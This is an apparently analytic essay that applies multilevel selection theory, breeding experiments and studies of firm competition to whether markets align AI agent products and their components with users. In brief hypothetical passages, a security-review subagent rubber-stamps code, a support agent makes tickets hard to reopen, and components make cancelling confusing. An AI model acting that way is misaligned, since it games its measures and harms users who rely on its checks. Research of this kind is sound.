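# Market selection among AI agent products: does competition between whole systems align their parts and serve their users?

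## Selection at two levels, and how it applies to AI agent products

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Companies sell agents as finished products, for instance as coding assistants, customer-service bots or research tools. Each product contains many parts, often from different makers, and its developer can replace most of them one at a time. Customers see little of this. They pay for or cancel the whole product, so their choices reward its parts only through the product's success.

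Similarly, in animals that live in groups, a trait such as sharing food can spread even when it puts the individual that has it at a disadvantage, provided that groups with many sharers do better than groups with few. The theory of multilevel selection, in which selection acts both between groups and between the members of each group, describes the conditions under which this happens. We can apply it to agent products to ask whether competition between products makes their parts work together, and whether the outcome benefits users.

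### What an agent product consists of

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and defined an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model. The harness runs the loop that alternates between calling the model and carrying out its actions. It also manages the tools, memory, permission checks, subagents and the points where users can plug in extensions. Harnesses vary greatly in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has roughly 100 lines of code and one tool, while Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, has 43 tools.

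*On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) gives an example of how the parts work together. A user asks Claude Code to add an endpoint to a web service, write tests, run a security review and open a pull request (a proposal to merge the new code). The main model hands the security review to a subagent, a second run of a model with its own instructions, its own working text and a restricted set of tools. The subagent returns only its final result. The main model then loads a "skill", a stored set of instructions for summarising pull requests, and calls an outside server to open the request on GitHub. Hooks, small commands that run at fixed points regardless of what the model does, can check the code's style each time the model writes a file.

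A component is any part of a product that someone can replace or retrain on its own, such as the model, a subagent, a skill or a server. The orchestrator is the model or program that assigns work to subagents and chooses tools, which in this task is the main model. Researchers already swap components when they test these systems. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), for example, ran Claude Code with four different models and OpenAI's Codex CLI with three. A whole product can also be a component of another company's product. OpenHands, an open-source agent that Barbaste and colleagues examined, can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable engines.

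### Lewontin's conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals differ from one another (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Where all three hold, a population evolves. Lewontin stressed that the argument requires few assumptions. The resemblance may be passed on through genes or culture, and the argument still holds if "individual" is replaced with "population" or even "community". He also remarked that biologists had plenty of theory about selection above the individual but almost no direct evidence for it.

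Agent products vary. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared five coding harnesses, which had between 4 and 34 built-in tools and different designs for memory and security. Products also differ in success, whether measured by sales, use or imitation by rivals. Selection between products, in the sense that some spread more than others, can occur even when all of them are growing. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in unlimited broth, and if one divides faster, its share rises. The same is true of two coding agents that both gain customers every month, if one grows faster than the other.

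Heredity is the condition that products may not meet. Coding agents don't reproduce, though a new release resembles the one before it, and developers copy from competitors. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses with their versions from a quarter earlier and found that Codex had copied Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks word for word and shipped an importer for Claude Code's sessions and settings. But Lewontin's condition concerns success, and a copied feature may not bring the original's success with it. A developer can also replace the underlying model between two releases, and the new release may then share little more than a name with the old one.

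The conditions look easier to meet for components. Several models, prompts or tools can fill the same slot, and developers and orchestrators keep some, call some more often than others and drop the rest. Selection within a product consists of these differences in which components people or programs keep, call or copy. Heredity is close to perfect, because a copied prompt or set of model weights is identical to the original. Selection also doesn't require biological reproduction. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated agents that each carried two "genes", one for the language model behind the agent and one for its attitude. After a round of games, each agent compared itself with another chosen at random, and the better the other had done, the more likely the agent was to adopt its genes. Rare random replacements served as mutation.

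It also matters where a product's components come from. Lean and Jones, in *The Evolution of Multispecies Populations*, distinguish communities that inherit their members from a parent community from those that assemble them from their surroundings. Aphids pass their bacterial partners directly to their young, but most species that depend on one another find new partners each generation. Lean and Jones argue that communities of this second kind are not units of selection, because parent and offspring communities don't resemble each other enough, although living in groups can still change which members prosper. A company that carries its own model and prompts into the next release is closer to the aphid, while a start-up that rents a model from an outside provider and connects it to public tool servers is closer to a community assembled from its surroundings.

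### Selection between groups and selection inside them

A trait spreads within a group when its carriers do better than their neighbours, regardless of how well they do in absolute terms. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams built his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* on this point, and concluded that a trait can evolve for the good of a group only through selection between groups. In ProSocial World's *Williams’ Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (2024), the biologist David Sloan Wilson extends this conclusion to any number of levels. Adaptation at a given level requires selection at that level, and selection at lower levels tends to undermine it.

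Wilson illustrates the two levels with the board game Monopoly. In an ordinary game, each player tries to bankrupt the others and has almost no reason to cooperate. In a tournament where the prize goes to the table that builds the most houses and hotels, the same players have a strong reason to help others at their table. In cancer, selection at the lower level prevails. A cell line that divides faster than its neighbours becomes more common until the body that carries them all dies. Lewontin described a case where the two levels limit each other. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle in the cell fluid crowds out the normal one whenever a cell contains both, but cells that contain only the mutant die, so it never takes over.

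Language models show the within-group effect too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had models play a game in which the players at a table must jointly reach a target contribution or risk a loss. When selection acted within a single table, it gave the most weight to Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its tablemates. At a risk setting of 0.9, models selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, against 76% for models picked at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favored a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at moderate and high risk. The winner also changed under weak selection and when the researchers removed one of the candidate models, but the mechanism is the one Williams described.

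Inside an agent product, the counterpart of the low contributor is a free-riding component, one that shares in the product's success without contributing to it. Suppose the security-review subagent in the Claude Code task approved almost everything after a quick look. It would be fast and cheap to run, so a developer who pruned subagents by speed and cost would keep it. The product would be worse, but the subagent would still benefit from every sale the other components had earned.

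Williams also claimed that selection between groups is almost always too weak to matter in practice. Wilson accepts the rule but rejects this claim, pointing above all to human cultural evolution, and holds that the balance between the two levels has to be studied case by case. That seems right for software too, where there is even less evidence. Wilson is also cautious about inferring group selection from group benefits. Beaver ponds may raise the diversity of an ecosystem, but he sees no reason to think that they evolved to do so, because nobody has shown selection between whole beaver ecosystems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* makes the general point that a benefit to a group is often not a group adaptation, because it has the wrong causal history. Similarly, the parts of a coding agent may work well together simply because engineers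 designed and tested them to, so the fact that they do doesn't prove that the market is responsible.

### Members or new groups: two measures of success

"Group success" can mean the number of members a group produces or the number of new groups it founds. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, repeats an example by the philosopher Samir Okasha in which the two measures give different results. Groups A and B each produce twelve offspring, but A's offspring form four groups of three, while B's form three groups of four. A is therefore more successful by the second measure, although the groups tie on the first.

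Lean and Jones tie each measure to its own kind of multilevel selection. In the first kind, we count members to see how common a type of individual becomes, and the group is only the setting in which that individual does well or badly. In the second, we count new groups, which requires groups to reproduce and their offspring groups to resemble them.

The difference matters in practice for agent products. The supplier of a model may care how many copies of it run across all products. The company selling the finished agent may care how many customers install it, or how many rival products imitate its design. An agent that starts fifty subagents for every task can produce many running copies of one model from only a few customers. Gardner avoids the choice by counting long-run contribution to later generations, which gives the same result whether it is summed over members or over groups. Other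 biologists still find the distinction useful, and Martins and Nomura (2026) report in *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies, that its significance remains in dispute.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an identity that makes the balance between levels exact. It splits the change in a trait's average into a part that comes from differences between groups and a part that comes from differences inside them. To apply it to products, give each component a value z, which is 1 if the component contributes to its product's success and 0 if it does not. Let w be the number of copies the component leaves in the next round. For each product, Z is the average of z (the share of its components that contribute) and W is the average of w. Finally, m is the mean of w over all components of all products, and Δp is the change in the overall share of contributors. If copying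 is faithful, so that a copy contributes exactly when its original did, then

m × Δp = Cov(W, Z) + average over products of Cov(w, z) within each product

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. So Cov(W, Z) measures whether products with more contributors do better. The other term measures whether contributors do better or worse than the other components in their own product. If products differ in size, larger ones get more weight in both terms.

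*The Price Equation* (2015) derives this in two steps. Price's general equation, applied to groups, gives Cov(W, Z) plus a remainder, which is the average across groups of W times the change in Z within the group. For any single group, that remainder is again a change in an average, so the same equation turns it into the covariance between w and z among the group's members. The derivation uses no biology, and the result holds for anything that can be counted and sorted into groups. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses the same two-level form for departments and firms, on the grounds that it requires no causal assumptions.

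An invented example illustrates the equation. Products A and B each have four components, of which three contribute in A and one contributes in B. Each component leaves 1 + 2Z copies on average, because every component benefits when its product does well. A contributing component leaves 0.5 fewer, because contributing puts it at a disadvantage.

In product A, where Z is 0.75, each contributor leaves 2 copies and the free-riding component leaves 2.5. In product B, where Z is 0.25, the contributor leaves 1 copy and the three free-riders leave 1.5 each. The contributors' share falls in both products, from 75% to about 71% in A and from 25% to about 18% in B. But A grows from 4 components to 8.5, while B grows from 4 to only 5.5. Of the 14 components that now exist, 7 contribute, so the overall share is still 50%. The between-product term of the equation is +0.09375 and the within-product term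 is −0.09375, so they cancel.

Nothing about the components has to change for the outcome to tip. It is enough to sort the same four contributors differently:

| Contributors in A and B | Between-product term | Within-product term | Share of contributors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | +0.09375 | −0.09375 | 50% |
| 4 and 0 | +0.375 | 0 | 71% |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | −0.125 | 43% |

If all the components of a product are identical, there is nothing to select among them, so the within-product term disappears and selection acts only between products. Gardner concludes from the general version of this result that groups will look designed for group success only if there is almost no selection inside them, for example because their members are clones or because some mechanism represses competition between them. Agent products could meet either condition. A product might run every subagent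 on the same model with the same instructions, or its developer might fix the list of components for the lifetime of a release, so that no component can gain at another's expense. Identical weights would not be enough if the subagents had different prompts and the developer kept some prompts and dropped others.

### When contributors spread

The general condition takes only a few more lines. Write b for the benefit (2 in the example), c for the cost (0.5) and k for the baseline number of copies (1). A component then leaves

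w = k + bZ − cz

copies. Averaging this over the components of one product gives W = k + (b − c)Z, so the between-product term equals (b − c) times the variance of Z between products. Inside a single product Z is the same for every component and only the cost differs, so the within-product term equals −c times the average variance of z within products. The variance between products and the average variance within them add up to the total variance, and the sum of the two terms is therefore

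m × Δp = b × (variance between products) − c × (total variance)

Contributors spread exactly when

b × (between-product share of the variance) > c

In the example, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between products is 0.0625, so the between-product share is one quarter. Population geneticists call this between-group share F_ST. Multiplying the benefit of 2 by one quarter gives 0.5, which equals the cost, so the proportion of contributors did not change. The share is 1 when products are pure, which meets the condition easily, and 0 when they are evenly mixed, in which case no benefit is large enough to keep contributors from declining. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, start from the same model and trace this threshold to work by William Hamilton in 1975.

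Chance alone provides some of that share. If developers filled their products by drawing components at random from one large pool, the expected share would be one divided by the number of components per product. With four components it is one quarter, as in the example. With eight it is one eighth, and contributors would decline at the same benefit and cost. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* relied on this kind of chance. Its agents played only four games each before selection, because over many games lucky and unlucky groupings would have averaged out, leaving little for selection between groups to act on.

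Small groups help in another way. A component in a four-part product that starts to contribute raises Z by one quarter, which brings it 0.5 extra copies and exactly offsets the copies it loses by contributing. It ends up with as many copies as before but falls behind its neighbours, who each gain 0.5. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* calls a trait "weak altruism" if it puts its carrier at a disadvantage only relative to its neighbours, and notes that such traits can spread even when groups form at random. If contributors get nothing back from their own contributions, contributing can spread only if they are grouped together more often than by chance.

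In the agent market, the between-product share depends a good deal on how differently products source their parts. If each company trained its own components together and kept them together, the share could be high. If most products rent the same few models and connect to the same tool servers, a customer who switches products has little effect on which components get copied. The imitation that Barbaste and colleagues documented would lower the share to the extent that it reaches the components that matter. No one appears to have measured the share.

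The formula also makes two assumptions that fit real products poorly. First, it treats components as alike and competing for the same places, but a model and a tool server do different jobs. Gardner handles groups of unlike members by comparing each kind only with its own kind across groups, which here means models with models and tools with tools. Gardner warns that it may then be impossible to describe the whole group as the thing under selection. Second, the formula gives every contribution a fixed value, but a subagent that writes good tests is worth more if the main model reads the results. Beheim and Bell show that when payoffs are interdependent in this way, a higher between-group share can sometimes hinder traits that benefit the group.

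Martins and Nomura emphasise that splitting the change into two terms does not by itself establish at which level selection acts. If product A outsold product B because of its advertising, A's components would still spread, and the between-product term would be positive even though those components had not contributed to A's higher sales.

### Two questions for any market in agents

The equation helps directly with one question, which is whether selection on whole products aligns their parts with the whole, in the sense that components which help their product succeed become more common. The answer depends on the benefit, the cost and the between-product share of the variance, all of which one could in principle observe. Breeding experiments with animals and competition between human firms offer some evidence of what happens in practice.

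The equation has no term for users' interests, so it cannot show whether selection also aligns the whole product with the people who use it. In the equation, a component contributes if it helps the product succeed, and success means leaving more copies. A component that catches security flaws has z = 1 if it brings in customers, and so does one that makes cancelling a subscription confusing, if it keeps them. Selection between products would spread either one, most effectively where the components cooperate best. Wilson notes the same pattern in animals and people, where competition between groups can produce impressive cooperation within them and warfare between them. The claim that market competition will breed selfish AI, which has both defenders and critics, concerns how products treat those outside them at least as much as how their components treat each other. How closely a product's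 success is tied to serving its users depends on what they can see and compare before they pay, and determining that requires evidence from outside the equation.

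## Breeding whole groups of hens, beetles and robots

Egg farms keep hens in shared cages, where the birds peck one another, sometimes to death. Farmers trim the hens' beaks to limit the injuries. In 1982 William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, set out to breed hens that could share a cage with their beaks intact by selecting whole cages. In experiments like his, the breeder controls how strongly selection acts on groups, so the experiments are a practical test of the balance that the Price equation describes.

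### Hens selected by the cage

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes the procedure. Each sire family, a set of hens with the same father, lived together in one cage, and Muir kept or rejected the family as a whole, according to how long its hens survived and how many eggs they laid. A hen gained nothing by outdoing her cage mates, because the family passed or failed together. The results over a laying year changed quickly:

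| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. The hens laid more eggs mainly because they stopped killing each other and so lived longer. Even at the old laying rate, 348 days of life would have yielded about 181 eggs. The weight of each egg did not change.

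For comparison, Muir kept a line of unselected hens in one-bird cages, where other hens could not peck them. Their mortality was 9.1%, so by the sixth generation the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone.

People often include a comparison with individually selected hens when they tell this story. In the introduction to ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, David Sloan Wilson describes a second line that Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage. These hens turned out to be the bullies, and Wilson shows a photograph of a cage of their descendants in which only three of nine are alive. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, also describe the hen work as a direct comparison, in which individually selected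 birds laid less and died more often.

The 1996 papers made different comparisons, however. Muir compared the group-selected hens with an unselected line. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, compared them with that line and with a commercial strain. Muir also says in the interview that breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg, so it is hard to see how anyone would have picked out the best layer.

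According to Muir, breeders moved hens into single cages to measure each one. They then made little progress, because a hen tested alone has no cage mates to injure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* quotes Muir's figures for commercial hens and his own, housed in groups of twelve without beak-trimming. After about 30 weeks, 40% of the commercial birds had died, against 4% of his. These figures compare his hens with ordinarily bred ones, so they don't show what deliberately selecting the top layer in each cage would have done.

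### What a fast-growing bird costs its neighbours

Experiments with Japanese quail contrast the two methods more cleanly. Muir and his co-authors distinguished the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight (the direct effect) from their effect on the weight of each cage mate (the indirect effect). Each cage held 16 birds. The estimated genetic variance was 24.6 for direct effects and 1.04 for indirect effects, and the covariance between the two was −1.2.

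The negative covariance means that birds with genes for fast growth tend to slow their neighbours' growth. For each gram that genes add to a bird's own weight, they reduce the weight of each of its 15 cage mates by about 0.05 grams (1.2 ÷ 24.6), or 0.73 grams altogether. A breeder who selected perfectly for direct effects would lose nearly three quarters of the expected gain.

An earlier experiment on the same quail population had somewhat worse results. According to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a line selected only on direct effects gained no weight over 23 rounds of selection, while deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. A line selected on both direct and social effects gained 0.52 grams per hatch.

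Indirect effects account for most of the total heritable variance, even though their own variance is only 1.04, compared with 24.6 for direct effects. Each bird's indirect effect falls on 15 others, so the contribution to the total is 15² × 1.04, or 234. Adding the direct variance and subtracting 36 for the negative covariance (2 × 15 × 1.2) gives a total of about 223. Muir says in the interview that pig breeders wrongly concluded that they could ignore indirect effects because these were a small part of the variance.

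The 2013 experiment then varied only which birds shared a cage. In one line each cage held a single sire family, while in the other no two birds in a cage came from the same sire family. The researchers ranked birds in both lines by the same statistical method, which draws on the performance of relatives. When relatives share a cage, that method automatically takes the cage's performance as a group into account. Over 17 rounds, the birds' weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. Housing relatives together raises the share of variance that lies between groups, and that share decides whether contributors spread in the model of agent products.

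However, selecting whole families increases inbreeding, because few families contribute to each generation, and the population loses genetic variants that later selection could have used. Muir and colleagues calculate that breeders could get close to the best possible response to selection by giving the group's performance only 20% of the weight.

### Beetle populations selected for size

In 1970, Lewontin wrote that there was almost no direct evidence for selection above the individual. Michael Wade's *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) reported an experiment on such selection. Wade kept many small populations of flour beetles and selected among them every 37 days. In one treatment, the populations with the most adults founded the next generation, and in another, those with the fewest did. A further series showed how population size changed under selection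 within populations alone. The selected lines diverged within three or four generations.

Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that after nine rounds of selection, populations in the high line averaged 178 beetles and those in the low line averaged 20.

These groups did not consist of close relatives. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments, notes that Wade's groups were formed at random and still responded to selection in both directions, whereas individual selection had no effect. The quail in mixed cages don't contradict this, because breeders weren't selecting whole cages in that line. Random groups vary less than families, so we would expect a weaker response, and Muir says breeders find one.

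Wade selected populations of flour beetles by size, and the beetles' behaviour changed in ways that helped produce the selected sizes. Flour beetles eat one another, and Goldsby and colleagues report that cannibalism rose in the lines selected for small populations and fell in those selected for large ones. Eating a neighbour benefits the beetle that does it, so selection between populations worked against selection within them in the large-population lines and in the same direction in the small-population lines.

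Cannibalism is only one cause of a small population. The count of adults on day 37 would also be low if females laid fewer eggs or the young matured more slowly, and Wade's criterion favored each of these equally. Which one evolves depends on the variation within and among the populations and on which traits are correlated. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level*, a study of two flour-beetle species, found genetic differences between populations in both size and emigration rate, and argues that correlations between such traits strongly affect what group selection produces.

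In his doctoral work, also with flour beetles, Muir selected individuals that could survive in a group on very little food. Their descendants grew faster rather than becoming thriftier, so they pupated first and could eat the slower pupae. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever AI customer-service agent closes the most tickets may end up with one that solves problems quickly or one that makes tickets hard to reopen.

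### Robot teams and evolving programs

Around 2010, Waibel, Floreano and Keller applied the same ideas to small robots that searched an arena for tokens and pushed them to a nest. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes a population of 1,000 robots in teams of ten, evolving for 300 generations. One robot could push a small token, but it took several together to push a large one.

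When the arena contained only large tokens, the robots evolved to cooperate because they could not score any other way. When it contained both large and small tokens, teams of unrelated robots went for the small ones, which served each robot's own score best. Teams of robots with related control programs pushed the large tokens together, although each robot could have scored more by itself.

The switch occurred where Hamilton's rule predicts, when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to others exceeds the cost to the individual. The condition for agent products is the same, with the between-product share in place of relatedness. The rule also means that the experimenter doesn't always have to score the team. Muir likewise says of animals that individual selection and group selection are the same thing if all members of a group are clones.

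These are early results with very simple robots and tasks. Winfield also reviews a later simulation in which Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on a small artificial retina. Networks selected for performance alone did the task with tangled wiring and adapted slowly when conditions changed. When the researchers added a penalty for connections, the networks evolved separate modules and adapted faster. As with the beetles, performance on the task did not determine internal organisation.

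Goldsby and her colleagues built a harsher test, in which selection within groups opposed selection between them. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. A program could copy itself faster by performing one of five logic tasks. Some tasks increased its speed more than others, so selection within a group favored the task with the largest increase. At regular intervals the researchers drew five groups at random and copied the one that performed the widest variety of tasks.

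With selection only inside groups, the average group ended up performing 0.77 of the 5 kinds of task. When the researchers also selected between groups, the average was 4.51. With both kinds of selection, it was still 3.66 when every task slowed down the program that performed it.

However, a little mixing between groups undid much of this. When 5% of new programs landed in a group other than their parent's, the average fell from 4.51 to 2.99, and at 20% it was 2.05. Making the gaps between contests ten times longer did less damage, lowering the average from 4.71 to 3.85. This suggests that agent products may suffer more from sharing components than from competing less often, although Avida is very different from a software market.

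Goldsby and colleagues also found that the programs had evolved to time their tasks to the contests. The programs performed worse in a world with a different interval between contests. The contests had selected for variety at the moment of measurement, which is slightly different from variety in general.

### Groups that cannot yet reproduce by themselves

A cage of hens doesn't produce a new cage of hens, so Muir had to supply the cages and arrange the matings for there to be any groups to select. The biologist Paul Rainey uses the term "ecological scaffolding" for cases where an outside structure plays this role, so that groups are selected as units before they can reproduce as units.

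Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, illustrates the idea with a pond in which oxygen is plentiful only at the surface. A single bacterium settles on each reed there and grows into a mat. Mats eventually become too heavy and sink, and a cell from a surviving mat colonises the empty reed. The gaps between reeds keep the mats apart, a mat's death makes room for another, and a new mat resembles its parent because it grows from one of the parent's cells. The bacteria cannot form a multicellular organism, but the reeds give the mats variation, reproduction and heredity, which are Lewontin's three conditions. A lineage whose cells grow fast but build mats that soon collapse loses to one whose cells put resources into a lasting mat.

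Rainey's group tested a version of this with two strains of bacteria that differed in colour. Sixty wells each started with equal numbers of red and green cells, which together look yellow. Every 48 hours the researchers chose the 30 yellowest communities, discarded the others and used two samples from each survivor to start new wells. Green cells grow slightly faster, and in a control series with 30 communities chosen at random, they had taken over every well after 35 rounds. Mixed communities persisted when the researchers selected for yellow.

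At the start, the red and green cells did not interact, and how closely a new well resembled its parent depended on chance in drawing a 100-cell sample. Selection on the whole community was enough to correct for this. Rainey expects that with more time, mutants would arise that tie the two strains together, for instance by physical attachment, and that the communities would then keep their colour without the experimenter's intervention. Theoretical models support this, but the experiment did not run long enough to test it.

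Rainey extends the argument to AI. If society required people to carry AI devices, and children's devices received copies of the algorithms on their parents' devices, selection could come to act on a person and their device as a unit. He worries about who would control such an arrangement. For agent products, the closest equivalent to a reed is probably the release, because its components succeed or fail together for as long as it lasts.

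### Breeders and markets

Muir says he expected group selection to work in hens because a breeder can remove the obstacles that theorists said it faced in nature. He controlled the size of the groups, filled them with relatives, kept birds from moving between them and chose which birds mated with each other. Nobody controls group membership this way in the market for AI agents. Developers decide what goes into their own products, but many rent the same models, and rivals can start using a component at any time. In Avida, a 5% rate of movement between groups was enough to do serious damage.

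A breeder also controls what gets copied. Muir and colleagues write that group selection is effective when, among other conditions, failed groups disappear entirely and no survivor breeds in a new group. But when an agent product fails, its model usually keeps running inside other products.

Finally, the breeder picks the outcome and measures it directly. Muir counted eggs and deaths in the kind of cage where the hens would live. Customers have only their own impression of a product, and many choose it after a short trial or based on someone else's test, which is closer to judging hens in single cages.

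This control doesn't guarantee a good outcome for anyone but the breeder. Mary Beth Sweetland of the animal-rights organisation PETA told The Christian Science Monitor that it was absurd to develop a less aggressive chicken when the industry should have been developing humane housing. Muir had selected for survival as well as for eggs, and his hens did live longer, but in the same kind of cage. He replies, in effect, that housing alone doesn't solve the problem, since deaths rose sharply when farms moved hens to large floor pens with no places to hide.

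Muir also describes how group selection fared in commercial breeding. One American company had long tested hens in family groups, for reasons unrelated to aggression, and he credits this for much of its rise to become the country's largest egg producer. A pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used group selection with great success until new owners bought it and dropped the group-selected lines. The pigs did well among their own kind, but farms often mix pigs from different breeds, and the new owners complained that theirs were "a bunch of pacifists" who got beaten up by the others.

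## Competition between firms and cooperation inside them

A firm is also a group whose members partly succeed or fail together, but customers, lenders and competitors, rather than a breeder, determine whether it survives. They usually don't know how well its staff get along. Firms are therefore the closest human precedent for a market in AI agent products. Economists have described this selection in evolutionary terms since at least 1950, when Armen Alchian published *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*.

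Economists at the time generally assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian pointed out that managers can't do this if they can't foresee the results of their decisions, and argued that firms don't need to maximise profit to survive. Firms that happen to make a profit stay in business, even if only by luck. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on random roads, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol stations can predict where there will still be traffic later, even though none of the travellers planned their route.

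A market can therefore fill up with firms that look well designed although nobody designed them that way. Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* gives a similar account, in which firms experiment and the market selects behaviour that looks optimised. A coding agent could likewise win customers because of a line in its prompt whose effect its developers never understood. But Alchian treats the firm as a single unit, so his argument doesn't explain how its members treat one another.

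### Why rivalry between firms might favor cooperation

*Darwin's invisible hand* (Johnson, Price and Van Vugt, 2013) describes a paradox in the popular comparison between markets and natural selection. People use the comparison to defend self-interest, on the grounds that the strong survive and everyone benefits. But firms are groups, and if selection acts between firms, it should favor employees who put the firm's interests ahead of their own.

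*Darwin's Invisible Hand* (2013), as summarized by ProSocial World, resolves the paradox by letting selection act on both levels. People evolved to cooperate in groups, but in ways that usually benefited them as individuals. They avoid free-riders, resent unfair treatment and compete for a reputation as good colleagues. These traits make the condition for contributors to spread easier to meet, because a helpful employee gets something back and so loses less by contributing.

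In Evonomics' *New invisible hand*, Van Vugt predicts that where selection between firms is strong, employees will be committed, rarely absent and unlikely to leave. Firms under weak selection should be inefficient and, at the extreme, suffer from fraud and theft by their own staff. Van Vugt also expects very strong selection to do harm, since firms may then turn to hostile takeovers or misinform customers and regulators.

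Much of this depends on human psychology. Employees are already disposed to cooperate under some conditions when they join a firm, so competition only has to bring that disposition out. A web-search tool has no such disposition, and a language model has one only if its training produced it.

### Trust among workers in competitive industries

*The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018), the best-known test of the idea, tests whether competition between firms makes workers more trusting. It measures trust with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. The figures below are from the pre-publication manuscript, *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality*.

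They began with 614 American workers surveyed in 2004 and measured competition in each worker's industry as the share of sales that did not go to the 50 largest firms. That share was 1.2% in chocolate making and 87% among used-car dealers. Workers were about 1.9 percentage points more likely to express trust when the share was 10 percentage points higher. Controls for income, education, job security and workplace size hardly changed the result.

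Newcomers to competitive industries were not more trusting, which is evidence against the explanation that trusting people choose those industries. The link between competition and trust grew with years in the labour market, although this pattern was significant only at the 10% level.

The economists turned to banking for stronger evidence. From the 1970s onwards, American states let in banks from other states, at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. The economists compared 17,455 survey answers from 41 states between 1973 and 1994. Trust was not rising before a state's reform. It stayed flat for about three years afterwards, then began to rise.

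The increase is 1.6 percentage points a year in the manuscript's main text and a little over 1 point in its statistical supplement. In ProSocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021), the Harvard evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich gives a rise of more than 12 points after about a decade. For states that adopted two banking reforms together, the manuscript's estimate is 19 points over ten years, roughly the gap in trust between college and high-school graduates.

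A German survey questioned the same people in 2003, 2008 and 2013. People became more trusting when they moved to a more competitive industry and less trusting when they moved to a less competitive one. The measure of concentration here was the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. Going from three equal firms to four lowers the index from 1/3 to 1/4. At the estimated slope of 0.45, that drop of 0.083 corresponds to a rise in trust of almost 4 percentage points.

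The banking reforms provide stronger evidence of a causal effect on trust, because their timing had little to do with earlier trends in trust. But cheaper credit may have affected trust in ways other than through competition at work, and Francois and colleagues acknowledge that state-level data can't settle this. The German data follow individual workers, but those workers chose to change jobs. A rise in trust did not predict a later move to a more competitive industry, which makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule out every other explanation.

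The study counted how many firms closed, but not whether those firms had less cooperative employees than the ones that survived, so it doesn't show that competition selected for cooperation. The survey also measured workers' trust in strangers, which is different from how a firm treats its customers, so it doesn't show that firms in competitive industries are more honest with customers.

### A game between pairs

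In the economists' laboratory experiment in France, each participant received €10 per round and chose how much to put into a pool with one partner. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally, so a participant got back only €0.75 of each euro contributed. Participants played 19 rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. About half of them played with an extra rule that a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a randomly chosen rival pair.

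Without the rule, the median contribution started at about €2 and fell below €1. With the rule, it started just under €5, soon passed €6 and stayed there until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of participants in the competitive game said people can be trusted, compared with 51% of the others.

A generous rival raised a participant's trust as much as a generous partner did, even though the rival's generosity put the participant's payment at risk. The economists infer that participants were learning how cooperative people are, rather than just feeling good about being paid.

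Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018) reports an objection from the researcher Oliver Scott Curry that virtually every theory of cooperation predicts more cooperation when the returns are higher. The objection seems right about the experiment. Under the extra rule, a participant who expects everyone else to contribute the full €10 earns €15 by doing the same and €10 by contributing nothing. No pair went out of business, and none founded new pairs. Tim Waring, another researcher, replied that human groups can undergo selection quickly because people pick up behaviour from one another, and that the study supports this.

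The distinction matters a good deal for agent products. People can respond to a new incentive within a few rounds of a game, but a model with fixed weights doesn't start checking its work more carefully when a rival product appears. Either its developer has to notice the competition and change the product, or a rival has to replace it.

It also matters whether competition is between groups or within them. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* found that rivalry between groups greatly increased cooperation within them and also raised average earnings. But in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014), acquaintances became less trustworthy when they competed with members of their own group. A developer who ranks subagents against each other and keeps the top scorers is creating competition within the group, regardless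 of how the product competes in the market.

### Whether firms copy themselves well enough to evolve

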